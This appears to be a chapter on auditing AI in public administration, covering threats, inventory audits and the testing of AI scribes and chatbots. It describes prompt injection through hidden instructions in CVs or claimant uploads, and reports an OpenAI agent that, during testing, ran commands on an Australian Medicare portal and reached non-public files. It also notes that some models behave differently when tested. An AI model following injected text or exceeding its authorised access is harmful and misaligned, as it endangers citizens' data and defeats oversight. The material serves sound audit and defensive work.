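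If someone alters a record in an ordinary database, investigators can undo the damage by restoring the record. A false example in a model's training data affects people who haven't yet made a claim, and removing its effect requires finding the example and retraining the model.

In a benefits office, honest mistakes in the training data are probably more common than sabotage. For example, a model trained on decisions made under the Department for Work and Pensions' faulty guidance on fluctuating earnings would have reproduced the error. It would also have scored well in any test that used the same decisions as reference answers.

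### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when a language model treats text in a document or message as an instruction instead of as data. In a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in his CV to approve him, and the model follows it.

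Many engineers compare this with SQL injection, an attack on ordinary databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. If a website builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor types in the surname box, a visitor can type a piece of SQL instead, and the database may run it. Attackers have copied or altered whole databases this way.

The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a marked gap and sends the surname separately to fill it. Because the command is already fixed, the database treats anything in the gap as a surname, even if it looks like a command. Attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL without this protection, and are now rare on websites.

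A language model has no such gap between instructions and data. The program joins the department's instructions and the claimant's document into one text, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers can put labels around the document to mark it as data, but the labels are part of the same text. They can also train a model to give priority to the department's instructions, or use a second system to look for suspicious documents. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but warns against any product that claims to stop them. Blocking known phrases does little, because an attacker can always reword. He concludes that there may never be a complete fix.

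He argues from how the models work and gives no figures for how often attacks succeed. He therefore establishes that a department can't rule out prompt injection, but not how often a benefits office will face it. Vassilev and colleagues also treat it as a broad threat, listing injection through outside material under attacks that stop a system working, attacks that corrupt its output and attacks that leak private information.

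The harm a prompt injection can do depends on what the model can do. Suppose a claimant uploads a tenancy agreement containing a hidden instruction. If the model only writes summaries, the worst result is a false summary, such as one that gives a higher rent, and a caseworker who opens the agreement can catch it. If the model can also approve payments, the document's author may in effect be able to approve one. If the model can search other people's files, the author may be able to access those too.

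Security engineers call a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority a "confused deputy". They can usually fix the confusion in conventional software, but David C regards language models as inherently confusable, so he recommends limiting their authority instead. He likes the rule that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose material it is processing. A model reading a claimant's upload could then see only that person's claim and could not approve anything. Ordinary software has to enforce the limit, because an attacker could trick the model into ignoring a limit written into its instructions. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a service that could not tolerate the remaining risk.

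A caseworker may notice the result of a prompt injection without realising the cause. She may see the wrong rent in a summary, assume the model made it up, and correct it. Only someone with the full text that went into the model can tell whether an injection caused the error, which is one reason to log inputs as well as outputs. Logs of failed actions are also useful because attackers often need several attempts.

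Agents combine several of these weaknesses. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, warns that poorly designed AI systems create new routes for attack by having too much access, relying on untrusted inputs and acting automatically without adequate safeguards. An agent that reads emails from the public and can issue certificates or search every resident's records could have all three faults. Some models also behave differently in tests than in use, so a successful trial is less reassuring than it appears.

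### Pressures inside the organisation

Suppliers have a reason to exaggerate how good their systems are. Australia's health department has warned doctors about digital scribes, AI tools that write up consultations. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA warning around digital scribe safety*, some suppliers advertise a 30% increase in revenue with no extra hours or patients. The department accepts that the tools make doctors more productive and reduce burnout, but says there is limited peer-reviewed evidence of their benefits. A revenue figure also doesn't show whether the notes are accurate. Even a true accuracy figure can mislead a department that receives photographs of crumpled payslips if the supplier measured accuracy on neat typed documents.

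Staff can start using AI without anyone buying it. A caseworker with a ten-page letter and a slow official system may paste the letter into a free chatbot. Auditors in Ontario have measured this practice. The department then has no record that she used a model, which model it was, or what she pasted. A private spreadsheet causes similar problems, but it leaves a file whose formulas someone can inspect.

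Pressure to process cases quickly can make a safeguard ineffective even while it is officially in place. Suppose an official has seven hours to check 40 AI-written summaries, or ten and a half minutes for each. Reading the original file takes eight minutes, so she has time to compare it with the summary. The department then raises the target to 80 because the tool has saved time. She now has just over five minutes per case, which is too short to read the file, and automation bias makes it easier to accept the summary unchecked. If the department measures only how many cases she closes, the higher target will look like a success.

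### The Medicare portal

An AI system that a public body neither bought nor uses can also threaten it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) records that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

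The agent was researching medical spending in an internal test at OpenAI. Documents that the government later gave to parliament show that it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body, then turned to the Medicare portal. According to OpenAI's email to the government, the model discovered that the server would run commands typed into the portal's public reporting page without requiring a password. This is a weakness in conventional software, in the same broad family as SQL injection.

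The access took place early on 19 June, Australian time. (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 18 June, the date in the United States at the time.) OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, when it wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

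The agency did not notice the breach for almost 12 weeks, and learned of it only because the company wrote to it. Cyprus Mail reports that the government would also investigate why its own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said that its models took actions it did not intend and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. The prime minister said in September that he did not believe the agent had reached personal information, though investigations were continuing.

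Ordinary databases face this threat as much as AI systems do. The Australian government's Protective Security Policy Framework warns that the most advanced AI increases the risk from known weaknesses and old systems. Services Australia already had many conventional privacy problems. The ANAO, Australia's supreme audit institution, counted 6,042 privacy incidents there in the three years to mid-2025. The agency reported 89 data breaches to the privacy regulator in 2024-25, up from 50 the year before. These figures count incidents involving personal information, so they don't measure how often outsiders get into its systems.

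Governments can't yet count on AI companies to report breaches promptly. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they could currently choose whether to report breaches and would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November 2026 the prime minister accepted every recommendation of a review into the OpenAI breach and promised mandatory reporting in a bill planned for 2027. The review recommends only that officials consider reporting rules and creates no duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

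### Who could notice each threat

Here, "technical auditor" means someone who has access to the logs and test results and can interpret them. The entries assume the department keeps those records.

| Threat | Caseworker | Manager | Technical auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different population or period | Unlikely from single cases | Yes, if someone tracks how many referrals prove mistaken | Yes, by comparing current claims with the training data |
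| Use beyond the intended purpose | Sometimes, if she knows what the tool was for | Yes, though the manager may have made the decision | Yes, from the documents and logs |
| Fabricated text | Yes, if she was at the interview or checks the source | Only if staff report it | Yes, in a sample with recordings |
| Supplier update | Perhaps, as a sudden change in style or quality | Yes, if corrections jump in several teams at once | Yes, from version records and repeated tests |
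| Claimants who learn what the system rewards | Sometimes, as the same phrases in many claims | Perhaps, if a queue grows without explanation | Yes, with a random group for comparison |
| Corrupted training data | Almost never | Almost never | Sometimes, but a targeted attack may escape |
| Prompt injection | The wrong output, but rarely the cause | Only if reports form a pattern | Often, from full inputs and records of actions |
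| Overstated supplier results | Yes, after some weeks of use | Yes, by comparing results with the sales claims | Yes, by testing on the department's own cases |
| Unapproved tools | Yes, among close colleagues | Sometimes, from the style of the notes | On the office network, but not on personal phones |
| Pressure for speed | Yes, usually first | Yes, though the manager may have set the target | Yes, if the system records review times |
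| Agent from outside | No | No, unless someone passes on a warning | Yes, if someone examines the server logs |

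## Audits of inventories, rules and controls

An auditor can find few of these failures in a department that has no list of its AI systems and keeps no record of what they do. National auditors therefore often start with how an organisation manages its systems, before anyone looks at the outputs. This kind of audit usually has five steps:

1. Find the systems. Auditors ask for a list and compare it with records that other people keep, such as suppliers' invoices.
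2. Sort them by risk, so that a model that can delay a benefit gets more attention than one that transcribes meetings.
3. Ask for the documents: the system's purpose, tests, contracts and privacy assessments.
4. Test whether the controls work. A control is a measure to prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that two people must approve a change to the code.
5. Report the results, usually to parliament as well as the organisation, and return later to see what has changed.

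To test a control, an auditor checks whether it works in practice as well as reading the policy that describes it. Suppose a department's rule is to close people's accounts on the day they leave. The auditor gets a list of leavers from the personnel office, picks 60 at random and checks whether their accounts still work. If four do, the department isn't always following its rule.

### Finding the systems

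In 2020 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's supreme audit institution, asked ministries for their most important algorithms, a term it uses for both rule-based systems and predictive models. Its report *Understanding algorithms* (2021) counts 86, about a third of which made decisions automatically. Almost no ministry had a complete list of its algorithms. The ministries also had no shared definition of an algorithm, so they disagreed about what to report.

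In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their use of AI. They reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, of which 167 were experiments. Only 5%, or about 22, appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations didn't know whether performance met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set any goals. The organisations reported their own systems, so the survey omits any that they forgot or chose not to mention.

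Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, has called on the new cabinet to invest in the register. It says smaller organisations lag on transparency because they have too few people to manage the technology as well as use it.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has a growing inventory of AI projects. Shaw, in *IRS's AI Work Hard to Track, Watchdog Says*, reports 68 projects in February 2024, of which 30 were in use. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US supreme audit institution, reports that the inventory had 126 active uses by June 2025. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that it had 225 by December. Some of that growth may reflect better record-keeping, since GAO found that the inventory left out some of the ways the IRS used AI.

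The Treasury's public inventory lists 61 of the 126 IRS uses, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. The other 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt because they were research.

Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in 2023, and 32 said they already used AI. Surveys and invoices miss the free chatbots that staff use without approval.

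### Sorting them by risk

The Dutch organisations classified most of their systems as "minimal risk". According to the full report by the court (Algemene Rekenkamer in Dutch), these classifications need checking because high-risk systems have to meet strict requirements under the EU's AI Act, which gives organisations an incentive to choose a lower class.

The wording of an inventory can obscure how a system affects people. A department could accurately describe a fraud model as a tool that "helps officials organise their queue" without mentioning that claimants whose requests enter the queue face a delay. An auditor can classify a sample of systems without seeing the department's labels, then ask about any that the department classified differently.

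A high-risk label doesn't guarantee action either. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the court told the Dutch House of Representatives that by July 2025 only 12% of the systems the justice ministry had itself labelled high-risk had passed the ministry's security approval.

### What the Dutch framework asks

In 2021, the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote its own framework for auditing algorithms because it found no suitable existing tool. It drew on privacy law, security standards and the National Audit Office's 2016 framework for reviewing models. It consulted experts and tried out the framework's questions on three algorithms. Auditors start with seven general questions, such as whether the system uses personal data and whether it advises staff or acts alone. The answers help them choose from 63 detailed questions, each tied to a risk.

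Eight of these concern governance and accountability. Auditors ask whether the system has a clear purpose, whether the organisation regularly assesses its risks, and whether it has enough expertise. They check that it has documented the system's whole life cycle, assigned responsibilities, set quality targets and written down its arrangements with suppliers. They ask whether anyone monitors the system regularly. For the Department for Work and Pensions' advances model, an auditor might ask who has the authority to withdraw it and how many mistaken referrals it would take for them to do so.

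The part on the model and its data has 24 questions. It was the hardest to develop, according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, because most of the new techniques fall within it. Some questions are about design:

- whether the purpose shaped the model and data, and whether the owner, developer and user all understand it
- whether the developers balanced performance against how easily people can explain the model
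- whether they documented the design, their reasons for it and the settings they chose
- whether users and others with a stake took part in development
- whether the organisation has published the model, told outsiders about its limits and arranged its maintenance
- whether the law allows any automated decisions, and whether someone updates the model when the law changes.

Other audit questions are about data and performance. Auditors ask whether the data represents the people the system will be used on, whether the data or the model is biased, and whether the developers chose the training and test data carefully. They check that the government controls the data and uses no more than it needs. They also look for checks on the system's inputs and outputs, suitable performance measures, a record of the model's quality, and monitoring while the system is in use.

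To catch models that look better in tests than they are, auditors can ask whether the developers kept training and test data apart, because a model can do well on cases it has learned from. They can also ask about target leakage, which occurs when a model's inputs include information that exists only once the outcome is known. For example, a fraud model whose inputs included the date investigators opened a case would do very well on old claims and fail on new ones, which have no such date.

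The 15 privacy questions mostly follow European data protection law. Auditors look for an entry in the register of personal data, privacy protections in the design and, where the law requires one, a privacy impact assessment. They ask who is legally responsible for the data, whether a statutory duty justifies using it, whether the system uses only what it needs, and whether the use fits the original purpose. They check whether any profiling or automated decision is lawful, whether people can opt out of automated decisions, and whether the system discriminates. Finally, they check how the organisation informs people, whether people can understand the system's logic and its effect on them, and whether there is a public privacy policy.

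Another 16 questions cover general computer controls. Some concern logs, back-ups, passwords, security in the design, protection against unauthorised access, and whether someone tests and approves changes to the code. Logs matter for AI systems because without them nobody can establish which version of a model scored a claim. The other questions concern access rights and user accounts. Auditors check whether access rights are current, whether they change when staff move or leave, and whether only authorised people grant them. They also check the number of administrator accounts, whether usernames identify people and groups, and whether administrators use a separate account for ordinary work. Other checks cover whether one person can hold conflicting roles, whether ordinary users can reach the underlying database, and whether different people request, approve and make changes to accounts.

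The court has no separate questions on ethics, but it links many of its other questions to seven principles: human checks on decisions, safety, privacy, fairness, attention to social and environmental effects, and the ability to explain both the procedures and the algorithm.

### What the audits found

The Netherlands Court of Audit first used the framework on a larger group of algorithms in 2022. It chose nine that were in use, based on their effect on people and businesses and the risk of irresponsible use, while covering different fields and types. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

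| Organisation | What the algorithm did | Result in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helped decide whether someone was medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matched traffic fines to number plates | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checked benefit payments | Met all requirements |
| Police | Forecast where and when incidents were likely | Several failings, including no check for bias |
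| Migration directorate | Checked whether foreign nationals were already registered | Several failings, including no agreement with its supplier on responsibilities |
| Identity data office | Assessed passport photographs | The same, and could not verify the assessments itself |
| Enterprise agency | Helped decide on pandemic support for businesses | Weak computer controls |
| Benefits department | Helped award housing benefit | Weak computer controls |
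| Social Insurance Bank | Assessed state pension applications | Weak computer controls |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The state secretary for digitisation promised to act, but the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

The court has continued to test algorithms in its yearly audits of ministries. In May 2026 it reported on iTrechter, software that the Dutch police use to search data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. Each search uses a profile of suspected criminal behaviour. When a vehicle fits the profile, the software produces a hit, and officers decide whether to follow it up. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* describes how auditors checked 48 risks in a motorway patrol team's use of the software.

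The police fully or partly controlled most of the risks. A public prosecutor has to approve each profile, which can run for at most a year. But the police had not carried out the privacy impact assessment that the law requires. For about half the profiles examined, they had not explicitly explained why they needed the personal data. They had also done nothing about indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral affects one group more than others.

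The auditors also found that the police did not track what happened after a hit on the motorway team's profiles, so nobody could work out how many hits officers followed up or how many of those led to anything. The officers adjust the profiles from experience, which may help, but without those figures neither they nor the auditors can tell whether one profile works better than another, or better than stopping cars at random.

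### What the law requires, and from when

European law will soon require much of this paperwork. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the EU's AI Act, in force from 27 July, had postponed the duties on high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding who can receive a benefit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act set a later deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems that public authorities already use when the duties begin. A department could therefore run an old fraud model for several more years before most of these duties apply, unless someone significantly changes its design.

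| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and stay aware of automation bias |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use |
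| AI Act, Article 49 | Developers must register the systems in an EU database, and public authorities must register their use of them |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies must document the purpose, data quality and likely effects of high-impact AI, and safely stop using AI that falls short |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments must publish an impact assessment before a system goes into use, and a person must make the final decision at the two highest of four impact levels |
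| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments must publish a record of tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly |

The American deadline was April 2026. The Canadian directive covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. The British standard has been compulsory for central departments since 2024, under government policy, not statute. By January 2025 departments had published only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

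Police and border agencies will register their AI systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.

In September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the agency's outside overseer, audited whether the IRS had met the American requirements. TIGTA examined five high-impact uses of AI that help the IRS select its work. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments completed under older guidance.

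The data also lacked documentation. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that only one of the five had any record of testing. IRS staff told the auditors they had checked the data in every case and found it suitable. They may well have, but an auditor can't verify a check that left no record, and the next data scientist can't repeat it.

The IRS agreed to finish the impact assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. All five systems were already in use. IRS managers said in July that they had received no guidance from the Treasury on implementing the memorandum, according to ExecutiveGov. But the IRS manual cites a December 2025 Treasury compliance plan and incorporates its requirements.

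### Complete files and wrong answers

A department can do well on nearly every question in this kind of audit and still run a system that gives wrong answers. For example, a Universal Credit calculator might count two wages in one month because payday fell on a Saturday. The calculator has a clear purpose and follows the legislation, and an auditor could find its logs, back-ups and access rights in order, but the claimant's award would still fall sharply that month. The question most likely to expose the problem is whether users took part in development, and a department could answer yes even if it had consulted only people whose paydays don't trigger the error, such as those paid on the 15th.

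Questions about bias have a similar weakness, because an auditor can answer them by checking a model's inputs, as the IMA did with the advances model, without counting the outcomes. The Dutch police could justify the characteristics in their profiles, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination, but the justification didn't show which drivers the profiles picked out.

Three Dutch algorithms passed their audit in 2022, so good management is possible, but drivers can't tell from that result how often the medical system is wrong.

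A system with poor paperwork may still work well. The Dutch organisations reported that 82 of the 141 AI systems they had stopped using performed as expected or better. Switching off an algorithm because it fails an audit can also do harm. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

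### Audit-washing and outside auditors

Critics use the term "audit-washing" for audits that make a system look trustworthy without testing it properly. Goodman and Trehu (2022) warned in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that inadequate audits, or audits without clear standards, can give false assurance. For example, a supplier might pay a consultant to confirm that it has an ethics policy, then advertise its fraud model as "independently audited". A council could then buy the model without realising that nobody had counted its errors.

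Auditors who depend on the organisation they audit have a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment is good evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report, although it doesn't show which change mattered most, and pollution readings are easier to recheck than risk scores.

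An auditor's independence is of little use without access, because a department that chooses what outsiders see will probably show them its best-kept files. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make organisations accountable for their algorithms, and that the rules under which outsiders take part need much more attention.

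The Netherlands Court of Audit had good access and could examine every algorithm it identified in 2021. It concluded that none was a black box to an independent auditor. Its audits still depend on the evidence available. For example, the police could not always demonstrate that iTrechter was secure, because some of the software was too old. The court also audited only iTrechter itself, not the cameras that supply its data.

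The court examines only three algorithms a year in its audits of ministries, according to *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to parliament from the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties). At that rate, it would need 144 years to examine the 433 systems in its survey. The court also does not enforce its findings. When asked how to improve oversight of the justice ministry's computer security, it replied that parliament should question the minister about progress.

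These are good reasons to want more outside auditors with a legal right to see systems and records, but weaker reasons to give up on inventories and paperwork, because an outsider has to know that a system exists before asking to see it. The court could choose nine algorithms by risk in 2022 because ministries had told it which algorithms they had in its 2021 survey. Without the survey, it would have had to choose from systems that had already caused a scandal.

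## Testing a system's outputs before purchase and in use

The most direct way to find out how often a system is wrong is to give it some work and mark the results. An auditor who only checks that the documents are in order won't learn this. Officials can run the test without seeing inside the system and with little knowledge of AI, but they have to know what a right answer looks like and decide beforehand how many wrong ones they will accept. When Ontario's government chose AI products to write up medical appointments, its evaluators found errors in the notes from every product it later approved.

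### Ontario's test of medical note-taking products

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, held a competition to create a list of approved suppliers of AI scribes for doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists. The Auditor General of Ontario's audit *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) describes the process. Suppliers first declared that their products met the requirements. Supply Ontario then scored the products out of 530 points and approved those with at least 371.

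For part of the score, Supply Ontario gave every supplier the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient. The suppliers ran the recordings through their products and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from two health organisations then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

| Error | Approved products that made it, out of 20 |
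|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy or a blood test that nobody had mentioned | 9 |
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests | 17 |
| Missed some or all of those details in both tests | 6 |

Some of the fabrications could mislead the next doctor. One note included "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses.

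The evaluators' findings had little effect on who won. Accuracy was worth 20 points, or 4% of the total, and the approved suppliers scored 12 on average. A supplier's presence in Ontario, including its local partnerships and the location of its headquarters, was worth 159 points, or 30%. Suppliers could earn another 53 points by accepting Supply Ontario's contract without changes.

Individual criteria also had no minimum scores. A product could score zero for accuracy, security and control of bias and still reach 371 points, although a supplier with no presence in Ontario would have needed full marks for everything else to do so.

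The auditors recommended giving these criteria more weight and setting a minimum score for each. Supply Ontario rejected the first recommendation, arguing that the existing weights were appropriate when combined with the mandatory requirements, but it agreed to set minimum scores in future. The minimum scores are probably the more important change. Without them, a supplier whose system lists the wrong drug in a patient's notes can make up the lost points elsewhere, such as by having a local headquarters, however heavily the buyer weights accuracy.

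Suppliers also produced the notes offline, with nobody from Supply Ontario watching. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and sent the best result, which would have made their product look better than it was. If a product recorded the right drug only half the time, a supplier that ran the recording five times would have a 97% chance of getting at least one correct note. The auditors found no proof that any supplier did this.

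Supply Ontario also relied on suppliers' word about security, privacy and bias. Eleven of the 20 didn't provide an outside security report or certificate, and five didn't provide assessments of privacy and security risks, though all declared that they kept the necessary documents. Suppliers had to describe how they controlled bias but didn't have to provide test results. A product that performs poorly with some accents could therefore have passed without anyone testing it on recordings of patients who have those accents.

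The results describe products available up to the summer of 2025, as participants noted at a meeting with the auditor general summarised in the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026). Suppliers have had time to improve them since. A later national programme offered funded licences to up to 10,000 primary care clinicians and included supplier testing and live demonstrations, so observed tests are practical even for a large purchase. About 90% of the clinicians in an evaluation of that programme rated the tools as valuable. That is a good reason to want AI scribes, but a doctor can value a tool that saves her an hour a day without knowing how often it leaves something out.

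### Designing a test

A department can avoid most of these problems with a fairly simple procedure:

1. Write realistic cases. Frontline staff list the situations they meet most often and the mistakes that would do the most harm, then write cases for both. The cases should be as untidy as real ones, including background noise on recordings.
2. Fix the reference answers before anyone sees an output. Two members of staff write them separately and settle any differences. If they can't agree, the guidance may be unclear, which is worth knowing before a machine has to follow it.
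3. Run the system under observation. An official operates it, the first output counts, and someone records the date, the version and exactly what went in.
4. Mark the outputs without knowing which supplier produced them. Markers count dangerous errors separately from minor ones, and a second person marks some of the same outputs to see whether the two agree.
5. Repeat the test after each update. The department keeps some cases secret, because a supplier that has seen them can adjust its product to pass, and adds new ones based on errors that staff find in use.

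The reference answer for a note-taking product lists what the note should contain and what it must not contain. For example, a council's housing office might test such a product on a recording of a tenant who is behind on his rent.

| In the recording | In the product's note | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| He owes two months' rent | "Two months' arrears" | Right |
| His employer has cut his hours from 30 a week to 18 | "Works 30 hours a week" | Wrong |
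| He has hardly slept and feels he can't cope | Nothing | Missing |
| Nobody mentions a repayment plan | "Tenant agreed to a repayment plan" | Fabricated |
| An officer will ring him on Thursday | "Officer to call Thursday" | Right |

Someone who read only the note would probably think it was fine. The missing line is especially hard to notice because the note makes sense without it. A marker with the list will look for a mention of his distress and not find one.

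The pass mark should reflect the harm each error could do. If each recording contained 20 details, including one sign of distress, and the office counted them all equally, a product that always missed the sign of distress could still score 95%. The office could instead require a score of at least 90% overall and set a limit on missed warnings about someone's safety.

### How many cases to test

Two recordings are too few to show that a product is safe. A product that gets the drug wrong in 10% of notes would have an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of passing both tests. The eight approved products in Ontario that didn't record a wrong drug may therefore include some that often do.

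The two recordings do provide some evidence about the products as a group. If every product made an error in only 10% of its notes, about four of the 20 would have made at least one error across two tests, but all 20 did. Either the products made errors far more often than that, or the recordings were harder than ordinary appointments.

The table shows the chance that a test finds no errors at all, for systems with different true error rates.

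| True error rate | 2 cases | 30 cases | 100 cases | 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 4% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 90% | 21% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 98% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

The arithmetic is the same as for sampling ballots. After about 300 tests without an error, an official can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free tests gives roughly the highest plausible error rate, so 30 such tests give 10%. This shortcut doesn't work for very small numbers of tests, such as two.

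If an error turns up, the official needs more cases to reach the same conclusion: 473 with one error, or 628 with two. Before starting, she should choose the number of cases and the number of errors she will allow. If she keeps testing until the figures look good, a poor system will eventually pass by chance.

At ten minutes to mark each note, 300 cases would take one person 50 hours, which is reasonable for a product that thousands of doctors may use. A small council might start with 30 cases, which is usually enough to expose a system that is wrong one time in ten.

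This arithmetic assumes that the test cases resemble a random sample of the system's future work. Results from 300 clear recordings of two people in a quiet room are little guide to how the system will perform at an appointment where a daughter interprets for her father. Similarly, 300 slightly different versions of 30 conversations don't count as 300 cases, because a product that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others correctly too.

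A test can also include enough people overall but too few from some of the groups it should cover. Auditors in Ontario found this problem in the evidence for the Document Verification Service, which will use face recognition to confirm people's identities before they use government services online. The supplier's 2022 test had 214 participants, a group the supplier described in its own report as "too small" and insufficiently diverse. Suppose 5% of them, or about 11 people, belonged to one ethnic group. Even if the system wrongly rejected 24% of people in that ethnic group, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that it accepted all 11 in the test.

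In 2023 the supplier tested whether the system could detect impostors, using only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. At the time of the audit, the ministry hadn't challenged the missing age groups and had no plan for more representative tests. It has since said that it introduced the service in phases, tested it with diverse users and offered alternatives such as in-person identity checks. The auditors haven't yet verified this.

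A department can test each small group separately. For example, if carers make up 5% of enquiries, a random set of 300 would include only about 15 of them, so the department could add more carers' cases and report their results on their own. It would have to give carers' cases less weight when calculating the overall error rate, or the extra cases would distort it.

### Tests that need no reference answer

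Writing reference answers is slow, and for some tasks nobody can say exactly what the right answer is. Two experienced social workers, for example, might summarise the same file quite differently. But a tester can change the input in a way that shouldn't matter and see whether the output changes. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and it requires little more than a list of questions and the time to work through them.

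The easiest consistency check is to repeat or rephrase a question. Someone testing a benefits chatbot might ask "Can I claim if I have a part-time job?" and then "I've got a part-time job, so I can't claim, can I?" If one reply is that they can claim and the other is that they can't, at least one is wrong, and the tester knows this without looking up the rule. If 12 out of 100 such pairs disagree, at least 12 of the 200 answers are wrong, so the error rate for those questions is at least 6%. It may be much higher, because the check misses cases where both answers contain the same error.

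The second wording also shows whether the chatbot tends to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. That matters in public services, where people often ask because a friend has told them something wrong. A tester can also put the same question in two languages, or raise a claimant's savings and check that the chatbot doesn't now say she is entitled to more.

A tester can look for bias by changing only a name or a gender in the input and comparing the outputs. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics swapped the gender in the care records of 617 older people from a London council, had language models summarise the original and swapped versions, and compared almost 30,000 pairs of summaries.

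Google's Gemma model described men's health problems more often and more directly than women's, and tended to play down women's needs. In one pair of summaries, an 84-year-old man was described as having a complex medical history and poor mobility. When the person's gender was changed to female, the summary described her as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such differences. A social worker who relied on Gemma's summaries might have judged the woman's needs to be smaller, although Rickman measured the wording and not the care anyone received. Both models date from 2024, so the study is more useful for learning how to test a system than for choosing one to buy.

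A language model can give different replies to the same input, so a single difference between the summaries of a man's file and a woman's may be due to chance. The tester should first run the same files twice to see how much the output changes.

The tester then counts which way the differences go. Suppose a tester runs 200 files in both versions and asks the model whether each case is urgent. The answers match in 176 pairs. In 18 pairs only the man's case is urgent, and in six only the woman's is. If gender made no difference, each of the 24 mismatches would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of 18 to six or more uneven would happen only about 2% of the time, so this result is good evidence of bias. Anyone can carry out this test with a word processor's find-and-replace function, but the tester needs to read the files for details that no longer make sense, such as a man with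 a history of difficult pregnancies.

A system can pass a paired test and still perform badly, since it may miss the same problems in both men and women. Paired tests are therefore a supplement to cases with reference answers.

### Chatbots that answer the public

Anyone can test a public chatbot. New York City launched one called MyCity in October 2023 to help business owners follow the city's rules. The news organisation The Markup reported in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) that the chatbot wrongly told employers they could take a share of workers' tips, and landlords that they didn't have to accept tenants with housing vouchers. A housing lawyer then tested it herself and got more false answers, including that a landlord could lock out a tenant.

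She knew the law, so she didn't need access to the model. Such tests show that the city had missed some very basic questions, but they don't show how often ordinary users get a wrong answer, because people who look for errors choose questions they expect to cause trouble. Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in 2026, said he planned to shut the chatbot down.

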